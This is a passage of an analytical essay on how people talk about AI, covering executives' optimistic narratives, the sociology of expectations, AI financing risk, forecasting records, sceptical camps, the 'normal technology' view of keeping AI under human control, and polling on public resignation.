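Barkett found that Altman and Amodei both describe the arrival of AI as something that happens to humanity in the course of its history. Altman presents the "Intelligence Age" as the next in a series, after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He writes that "we", after thousands of years of discovery, worked out how to melt sand, add impurities and make computer chips that can run AI. He sums up the research in three words, "deep learning worked", and leaves out investors, rival research programmes and decisions about where to spend billions of dollars. Barkett compares the effect to water reaching the sea, which is almost the image that Mechanize's founders chose for their own argument. Amodei gives a moral version, writing that ordinary intuitions about fairness lead towards democracy and the rule of law, that humanity was already heading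 there, and that AI can get it there sooner.

Barkett identifies three further habits. Both authors distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei, for instance, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that the human lifespan will double. Both mention risks in a way that leaves the optimism intact. And both describe a future that only companies like theirs could bring about, while hardly mentioning revenue, investors or competitors.

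The point about natural history is well supported, since Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it. Barkett is less convincing when he argues that Amodei's concessions make no difference to his argument, because they limit what Amodei predicts. Barkett reads the phrase "eternal 1991" as a forecast that liberal democracy will triumph for good, but Amodei offers it as the optimistic outcome of a very difficult strategy and writes that such a triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Amodei is also very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in a single year.

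Barkett concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders to tell this kind of story, whatever they might prefer. Two essays are thin evidence for that, and he acknowledges that he had no comparable company for contrast and no evidence about how readers responded. The companies' position does not seem to determine the dates their leaders predict, however. Lockwood, who keeps a list of such predictions, records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, while the head of the Chinese company Baidu thought it was more than ten years away.

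### How promises attract money and create obligations

Sociologists can study the effects of a promise before anyone knows whether it will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose studying how people use predictions to raise money, coordinate work and cope with uncertainty, which they describe as looking at the future instead of into it. They draw on Harro van Lente, who wrote that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) brought this research together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In Barkett's summary, they argue that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

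The process usually begins when someone claims that a technology could solve an important problem. If funders and engineers find the claim credible, they turn it into targets with dates. Other companies and governments then start planning around those targets, and even people who doubt the original claim begin to feel obliged to take part because staying out looks reckless. When a target is missed, those who have already invested usually have more reason to set a new date than to give up.

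*The Intelligence Age* pairs its promise about AI with an obligation to build infrastructure. According to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), Altman warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that wars get fought over and mostly a tool for the rich. A reader who accepts the promise therefore has to support building more chip factories and power plants. That same week, OpenAI was reportedly close to raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, so Altman had a strong reason to describe how valuable AI would become.

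Amodei's date for powerful AI moved back by about a year between October 2024 and January 2026. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2025, as Lockwood records, he repeated the time frame in an essay on export controls, where he used it to argue that the United States should keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, "as I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", but it had also been one to two years away when he wrote that essay in October 2024. Brown and Michael note that people commonly redefine old expectations to fit what happened later.

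A one-year delay is small for a forecast of this size, and 2026 was always Amodei's earliest date. Anthropic also raised its money partly on the strength of its existing business. According to the same funding announcement, its annual rate of revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion.

Other fields have fared much worse. Brown and Michael's main case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, which once seemed to offer surgeons a convenient supply. Researchers found that a patient's body might reject an organ from an animal too unlike a human, but that an animal similar enough to a human might pass its diseases to the patient.

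### Borrowing against the promise

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures, even after recent falls.

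In circular financing, money circulates among companies that depend on one another. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which needs enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips. Such a deal can be sensible for both companies, but outsiders then find it harder to tell how much demand comes from paying customers. If one company gets into trouble, its investors, suppliers and lenders may suffer too.

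Debt also makes the timing of profits more important. If large profits arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, shareholders can wait, but a company has to keep paying interest on its bonds. British investors lost heavily on railways in the 1840s, although railways went on to transform the country. The Bank's warning could therefore be correct even if Altman is right about the technology. It also concerns people who may not follow his predictions, such as members of pension funds that own the bonds.

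### Criti-hype and the charge that doom is marketing

Warnings can help to sell a technology too, even when the critics mean to oppose it. The historian Lee Vinsel made this argument in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), where he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's claims but presents them as bad news. He had in mind critics of social media who believed what the companies told advertisers about their power to steer behaviour, and called that power a menace. Vinsel also objected that such critics neglect more ordinary harms, which are easier to document and often easier to fix.

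Some people go further and accuse AI companies of spreading fear deliberately. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain regulation that would suit it. Quartz said Amodei's January 2026 warning came "from a podium built out of venture capital". Such warnings could help a company commercially, because an investor who hears that a product could overturn the balance of world power may conclude that it is worth owning, and strict rules can be easier for a large company to follow than for a small one. But warnings also frighten customers and encourage laws that the company would not have chosen.

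The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that many of the people making them have given something up to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he did not know that when he refused.

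Sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Nor is one person's sacrifice evidence that executives who keep both their jobs and their shares are sincere. Vinsel's objection also still applies, because even an honest critic can repeat an inflated claim. The strength of a criti-hype accusation therefore depends on the evidence that the claim was inflated.

### Missed forecasts and overtaken ones

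AI researchers have a long record of promising too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they still could not. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists, who advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses as well as reading images. Hinton later said that he had meant only the reading of images and had been wrong about the timing.

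In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that people have been announcing an imminent AI revolution for seventy years. He quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 of reading every day that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would soon take over people's jobs. Dreyfus was right that the computers of 1972 did these things badly or not at all, but computers now do the first three very well, so his list is weak evidence that the promises are empty.

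Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best AI model to solve about 13% of them by June 2022. Google's model Minerva solved 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

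Rehak's own paper quickly became outdated. He wrote in 2025 that language models are built to imitate the style of texts and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". Eighteen months later, systems built around such models were proving theorems that nobody had proved before, so they could not have been merely imitating existing proofs.

These cases can't show which kind of error is more common, because there are few of them and they were clearly chosen for being interesting. But they suggest that "hype" is too broad an accusation. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do. Hinton was wrong largely about how hospitals would respond to software that reads scans, and a critic who concluded from his mistake that the software would stay poor would also have been wrong. Recent forecasts of how well AI would do on tests with clear answers have often been too low. A string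 of failed predictions is a good reason to ask for evidence about the next one, but it isn't enough to show that the next one is wrong.

### Who decides, who pays and who waits

Altman writes that people should have a lot of freedom in using AI, within "broad bounds society has to decide on". He wants the conversation about those bounds to start soon, but he does not say who would take part or what would happen if they disagreed with OpenAI. Until someone settles these questions, companies set most of the bounds themselves. Barkett notes that both essays present people in poor countries as the main beneficiaries of AI, but not as people with a say in building it.

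The drawbacks get less attention than the benefits. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and trusts that the world will be getting rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. That wealth would do little to help someone who loses a job several years before legislators agree on such a policy. He also reports that an average question to ChatGPT uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second. But this figure can't be used to work out the effect on a household's electricity bill, which depends on how many data centres the local grid has to supply and who pays for the new power lines.

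Even good technology can spread slowly. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, suggests that life has changed so little because most people don't know what AI can already do, or don't get round to using it. Amodei takes the problem more seriously than most optimists. He says nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or what he considers misplaced fears. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival, and says even that would take a huge effort from charities, companies and governments.

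## The view that AI's powers are exaggerated

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton described a camp of critics who think that AI "is fake and it sucks". Riley (2024) replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton was wrong about both who the sceptics were and what they believed. Labels like Newton's conflate at least three claims. Some critics hold that language models produce text without understanding it, and others that "AI" is mainly a marketing term. Still others think AI is very powerful but will spread through the economy about as slowly as electricity did. People can hold any one of these views without the others, and the events of 2026 weakened some far more than the rest.

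### What AI could and could not do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me".

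The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid. People soon shortened it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had not expected one before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

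Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The question concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant of a large table quick to compute. The permanent has no such shortcut, and the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

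AI also makes mistakes in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers containing results from an internal model, and it has since retracted some because of errors, as CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) notes.

AI agents can also be less dependable than you would expect from their test scores. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the problem in a July talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a firm could then give it. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it nearly useless to the firm. None of the agent tests his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

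Unpredictable failures matter because most jobs consist of many steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). This is only an illustration, because real agents can catch some of their own errors. Narayanan's team tested models that three frontier companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team's measures of reliability included whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes and can tell whether it has succeeded.

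### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance). They described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how words combine in its training text, without reference to meaning. They also worried about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text from the internet, and readers' habit of finding an author's intention where there is none.

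That habit is much older than ChatGPT. Rehak recalls ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. It mostly inserted the user's words into stock questions, and Weizenbaum was astonished that people credited it with empathy.

The argument is strongest as a claim about meaning. A child learns the word "kettle" in a kitchen, where there is a kettle to see, but a model that processes only text has nothing to connect the word to the object, however much text it processes. A fluent sentence from such a model therefore doesn't show that anyone has checked whether it is true. This warning was useful in 2021 and still is, but the description fits current models less well, because companies now also train them on images and reward them for reaching correct answers in mathematics and programming.

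Many people also concluded that these systems could only ever recombine what humans had already written. AI's new proofs have refuted this. Lean contributed no ideas to them, because it only accepts or rejects steps. A defender of that view could still credit Lean, since a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and keep the few that pass. But wrong arguments vastly outnumber right ones, so blind guessing would have had no realistic chance of completing even the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof.

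The proof does not settle whether Claude understands anything, and people, including Alpöge, do not yet understand all of it. Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the method to strip-mining. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complains that the proof doesn't answer "why?" These are serious losses for mathematics. But for most decisions about AI, whether a system understands what it is doing matters less than it seemed to in 2021, because the system can do a person's job, or a great deal of harm, either way.

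### "AI" as a sales term

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a broader attack in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that companies use the term "AI" for many kinds of automation that have little in common, and that the name makes each of them sound more intelligent than it is. Bender and Hanna want people to ask what exactly a company is automating and who gains from it.

The term "artificial intelligence" has helped to raise money from the start. According to Rehak, American computer scientists introduced it in 1955 in a proposal for research funds. Rehak calls today's loose usage "Zeitgeist AI" and cites a 2022 German report that found public authorities often described conventional software projects as AI.

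Inflated claims can also hurt people. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis.

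But a label as vague as "AI" is a poor guide to how well any one product works. The sepsis tool's failure is no evidence about Claude's mathematics, so critics are wrong to judge everything called AI by its worst products. A salesman who cites Claude's mathematics to sell the sepsis tool makes the same mistake. After November 2026 nobody can reasonably call the strongest systems a con in the sense that they don't work.

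Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as experts has held up better. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists deferred to people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and ignored its critics or treated them as mere sceptics.

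The Riemann proof makes this concern more pressing, since an employee of one company produced it with that company's own model. Who owned such systems would hardly matter if they were useless. People can also distrust the companies and still take the technology seriously. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that executives who call for a slowdown may be acting in their own interest, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

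### A powerful technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a major technology, although the word "normal" and their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, can suggest otherwise. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In his July talk, Narayanan said, "We're not AI skeptics," and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they chose the word to oppose the idea of AI as a superintelligent being outside human control. Some critics of the industry dislike the label, including Watters (2026), who argued against it to an audience of educators in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

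The theory depends on separating what a technology can do from what people do with it. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan divided this last part into early adoption and a much slower stage he calls adaptation, when organisations change to suit the technology.

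| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Physicists discover how electromagnetism works | Companies train language models | Hardware, cost, a shortage of new ideas |
| Products | Engineers make motors and appliances | Companies build coding agents | Costly errors, knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace steam engines | Programmers learn to direct agents | Habits and skills |
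| Adaptation | Owners redesign the whole factory | Perhaps each team gets its own software | Organisations, training and law |

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with electric power and gained little. They eventually realised that they could send power wherever it was useful, which let them arrange the building around a production line. That also meant hiring and training workers differently. The benefits took until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to appear in productivity figures.

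Narayanan thinks software engineering is following the same pattern. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the job. If AI makes that third ten times faster, a whole project takes 70% as long, so engineers get through about 1.4 times as much work. Even if coding took no time, they would get through only 1.5 times as much.

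Counting users can also make adoption look further along than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan made a similar point to the publisher O'Reilly, citing figures Altman had released. On a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People have since had more time to change their habits, so these figures are better evidence that a lag exists than of its current size.

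In the first half of 2026, the evidence on jobs mostly supported Narayanan and Kapoor. In May the journalist Derek Thompson found that employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had looked vulnerable, such as radiology. But findings vary by source and date. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, while in July 2026 Narayanan said that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable. Total employment figures also may not show that a firm has stopped hiring beginners if it keeps its present staff.

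The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If it does, the calculation about software engineers fails, because AI will speed up the other two thirds of the job as well. Electricity may also be a poor guide to timing, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories, while a new company that starts out with AI agents has nothing to rebuild. Such a company may drive slower rivals out of business before they have adapted.

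Narayanan answers that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, and that judgement and creativity are not such tasks. The November proofs fit this pattern because mathematics can be checked. Running an economy is different. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* says that people, unlike prime numbers, may change their behaviour as soon as they hear a forecast.

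Narayanan's doubts about AI's creativity have held up less well. In a July talk, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated fields, though he called his explanations hypotheses. Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely require either a new type of mathematics or such a connection. Four months after Narayanan's talk, Claude helped produce a proof. Alpöge says he had already combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting before Claude got further than he had, so a person may have made the first connection. Even so, the claim that AI is nowhere close no longer holds for mathematics.

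### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They expect capability to keep growing. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring that much power.

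Engineers can already limit a program's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Stock markets added such cut-offs after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting.

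Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have good reason to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The example is encouraging, but it comes from an industry in which crashes are visible and regulators can take a company's cars off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they accept that companies in many industries cut corners on safety until regulation stopped them.

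Frontier companies are a weak point in the argument. They can use a new model to develop the next one without waiting for customers to change their habits or regulators to give approval, so most of the delays in the theory hardly apply to them. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the methods behind the proof should work on anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI. Narayanan partly agrees. He thinks AI could soon make models much faster and more efficient, and he says his framework holds only until such a discontinuity makes the future unlike the past. But he points out that self-improvement inside a laboratory could not solve the problem of clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

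Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals either, because an attacker can use a new model immediately, without reorganising a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such bans would help for a few months at most, until others caught up. They would rather work on what they call resilience, for instance by finding security holes in hospitals and power grids before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

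Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. They describe a long series of stages from invention to adaptation, and people can intervene at many of them. Narayanan said that a future in which AI owned companies and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI had good goals, and that preventing it would take policy and politics. He and Kapoor have shown that institutions could keep control of AI, but whether they will depends on what people do at each stage.

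### Three questions about the history of technology

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Amodei, who is mostly hopeful, and Yudkowsky, who is not, both belong to the first group. Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree more about how to interpret the history of technology than about AI systems themselves. They identify three questions on which everyone in the debate takes a position, often without noticing.

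The first question is whether anything that isn't alive can be intelligent, and how anyone would know. The philosopher John Searle thought intelligence might depend on features of biology. Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, pointed out that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Fisher and Severini doubt that measurement can answer the question, because people disagree about what intelligence is.

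Forecasters also disagree about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a single curve from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to predict more than ten years ahead. Predictions based on such long curves have a poor record. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

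People disagree about whether progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down. Fisher and Severini treat this as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Economists have estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If so, the world must increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year, or eightfold in 39 years, just to keep the same pace. AI might supply that effort, or it might run into the same bottlenecks. Sceptics' forecasting methods are no more reliable than believers'. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's main opponent, argued that growth always levels off, and in 2005 he fitted a curve that put the ceiling for internet use at around 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%.

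Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can answer these questions by inspecting a model, but they give too little weight to evidence about what the machines can do. For example, they report Acemoglu's sceptical argument that AI which learns from people will not do better than people. That is a claim about what a technology can do, and the Riemann proof is a clear counterexample. The proof is much weaker evidence about the race with bottlenecks, since mathematicians need no laboratories or patients.

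### How underrating AI forfeits influence

Critics who underrate AI often want to restrain the companies that make it, but underrating it can lead them to raise the wrong objections. Suppose a government plans to let software decide claims for disability benefits. Campaigners could object that the software makes too many mistakes, and they might win for a year or two, but they would lose the argument once it made fewer mistakes than human officials. Better software would not weaken a demand that every claimant be able to appeal to a person.

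People who repeatedly underestimate AI also lose credibility on other points. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accused Pinker, a psychologist, of doubting with each new generation of models since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, so he is not a neutral judge. But Pinker also argues that even a very intelligent system must learn about the world through observation and experiment, which is close to Narayanan's point about clinical trials. Readers who remember the missed predictions may pay less attention to this argument.

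Whole professions can lose influence in the same way. Fisher and Severini write that scholars in the humanities and social sciences often dismissed questions about the long-term future of technology, especially when people in the technology industry raised them. The debate went on without these scholars and without academic review. Bender is right that the industry has come to define who counts as an expert on AI, but some of the industry's critics made that easier by dismissing the subject as unworthy of their attention.

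The loss may be greatest in ordinary workplaces, where most of the adaptation Narayanan describes will happen. He doesn't expect AI companies to work out how everyone else should reorganise, just as electricity companies did not work out how factories should use their power. Someone else will have to do it, and may have less time than there was with electricity. A nurses' union that assumes hospital software will never work has little reason to bargain over its use. By the time the software does work, managers and suppliers may already have decided how many patients each nurse looks after.

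## The view that ordinary people can do nothing about it

Most people who will live with AI don't build it, invest in it or regulate it, and many of them have concluded that their opinion makes no difference. In September 2025 the website Live Science asked its readers whether humanity should stop AI before it surpasses human intelligence. Of the 1,787 who answered, 46% wanted to stop developing it immediately, and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. But most of those who left comments thought it was too late even for a delay, according to the site's article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*.

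These readers chose to take part, so the percentages can't be used to estimate public opinion. But the comments show how people express resignation when they dislike where AI is going and believe they cannot affect it.

### Three beliefs behind resignation

People may give up because they think nobody can change AI's course, because they think somebody could but not people like them, or because they think those in power could but won't. Theusch, the truck driver in Minnesota, said only that he had no control himself. Stewart, the teacher in Utah, complained about politicians of both parties to the Associated Press, in a story that the Los Angeles Times carried: "You're all just sitting there." She was not resigned, because she still wanted them to act, but someone who shared her opinion of politicians and had stopped expecting better would be.

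People can feel powerless over AI for different reasons, and each calls for a different response. Historical cases in which societies held back a technology would count against the belief that nobody can do so. Those cases would not help someone who feels too small to matter, though joining a union or a campaign might. Voters who think officials are unwilling to act can try to replace them.

### Digital resignation

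In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), the communication scholars Draper and Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this digital resignation. For example, someone who needs a phone clicks "agree" on terms they can't negotiate. The company can record the click as consent, although the customer may have agreed because they felt powerless.

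Draper and Turow consider this a rational response to surveillance. They also argue that companies' routine practices encourage the feeling of helplessness, which benefits those companies. The article proposes a theory, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

Much of this seems to apply to AI. In April 2026 King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, and 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. Only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in the future, so at least 22% preferred to avoid AI but didn't rule out using it. Companies also build AI into services that people already rely on. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

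The comparison has limits, because people who keep their data from a company get some protection from that company, but a truck driver can lose his job to AI even if he never uses it. Using AI also isn't in itself a sign that someone has given up. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, found that 73% were willing to let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks.

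### Worry and the demand for control

Pollsters have measured concern about AI many times. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about regulation. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported surveys for The Economist and Politico. Stone's *The UK AI Compass* (2026) combined a British survey with five focus groups.

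| Source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | December 2025, 2,911 UK adults | Pace of AI | 65% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow |
| Tech Newsday | May 2026, Americans | Pace of AI | 71% too fast |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June to July 2026, 1,320 US adults | Government regulation so far | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
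| The Blaze | September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Los Angeles Times | October 2026, US adults (AP-NORC) | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Few people want to end AI altogether. In a survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people tended to favour slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules at all.

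Optimists often want more regulation too. In the spring wave of its survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" thought the government had done too little. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

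GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that the exact percentages depend on the wording. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, but nearly two thirds had supported one a year earlier in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The earlier survey described a pause "until safety is proven", which gives people a reason to stop and a condition for starting again. Because of this difference in wording, the two figures don't show that Americans had become less cautious.

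Opinion is often more hopeful outside rich countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, while those in Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many Nigerians may have no more influence over a company in California than Theusch does, but those who like what they expect from AI are not resigned to it.

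### How rarely pollsters ask about resignation

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction that it is essential to understand whether people feel they influence AI's development. The published results, from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, cover risks, benefits, research funding and the morality of creating AI, but not whether people feel they have that influence.

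Kennedy and colleagues came closer. In their survey, 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether companies and others use AI in their lives, 30% said they had some and 13% said they had a lot. The survey also found that 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024. Because 57% and 61% add up to 118%, at least 18% of Americans must have said both that they had little or no control and that they wanted more, and as many as 57% could have. Some of these people may still expect to get the control they want. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) found a similar pattern in healthcare, where 53% thought they had little or no say and 63% wanted more.

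These questions are about AI in a person's own life. In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults about AI's overall course. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Of those surveyed, 75% expected somebody to develop "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of work, and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

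The question asked for a forecast, so the answers don't show that belief in inevitability is widespread. People can expect a technology to arrive and still think governments could stop it if they tried. The survey had also told people that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already working on expert-level AI, which may have made its arrival seem more likely.

Expecting advanced AI also did not make people give up on controlling it. Nearly three quarters of the sample supported slow, heavily regulated development. Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI could already do, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who scored lowest. The highest scorers were also more likely than the lowest scorers to support strong regulation.

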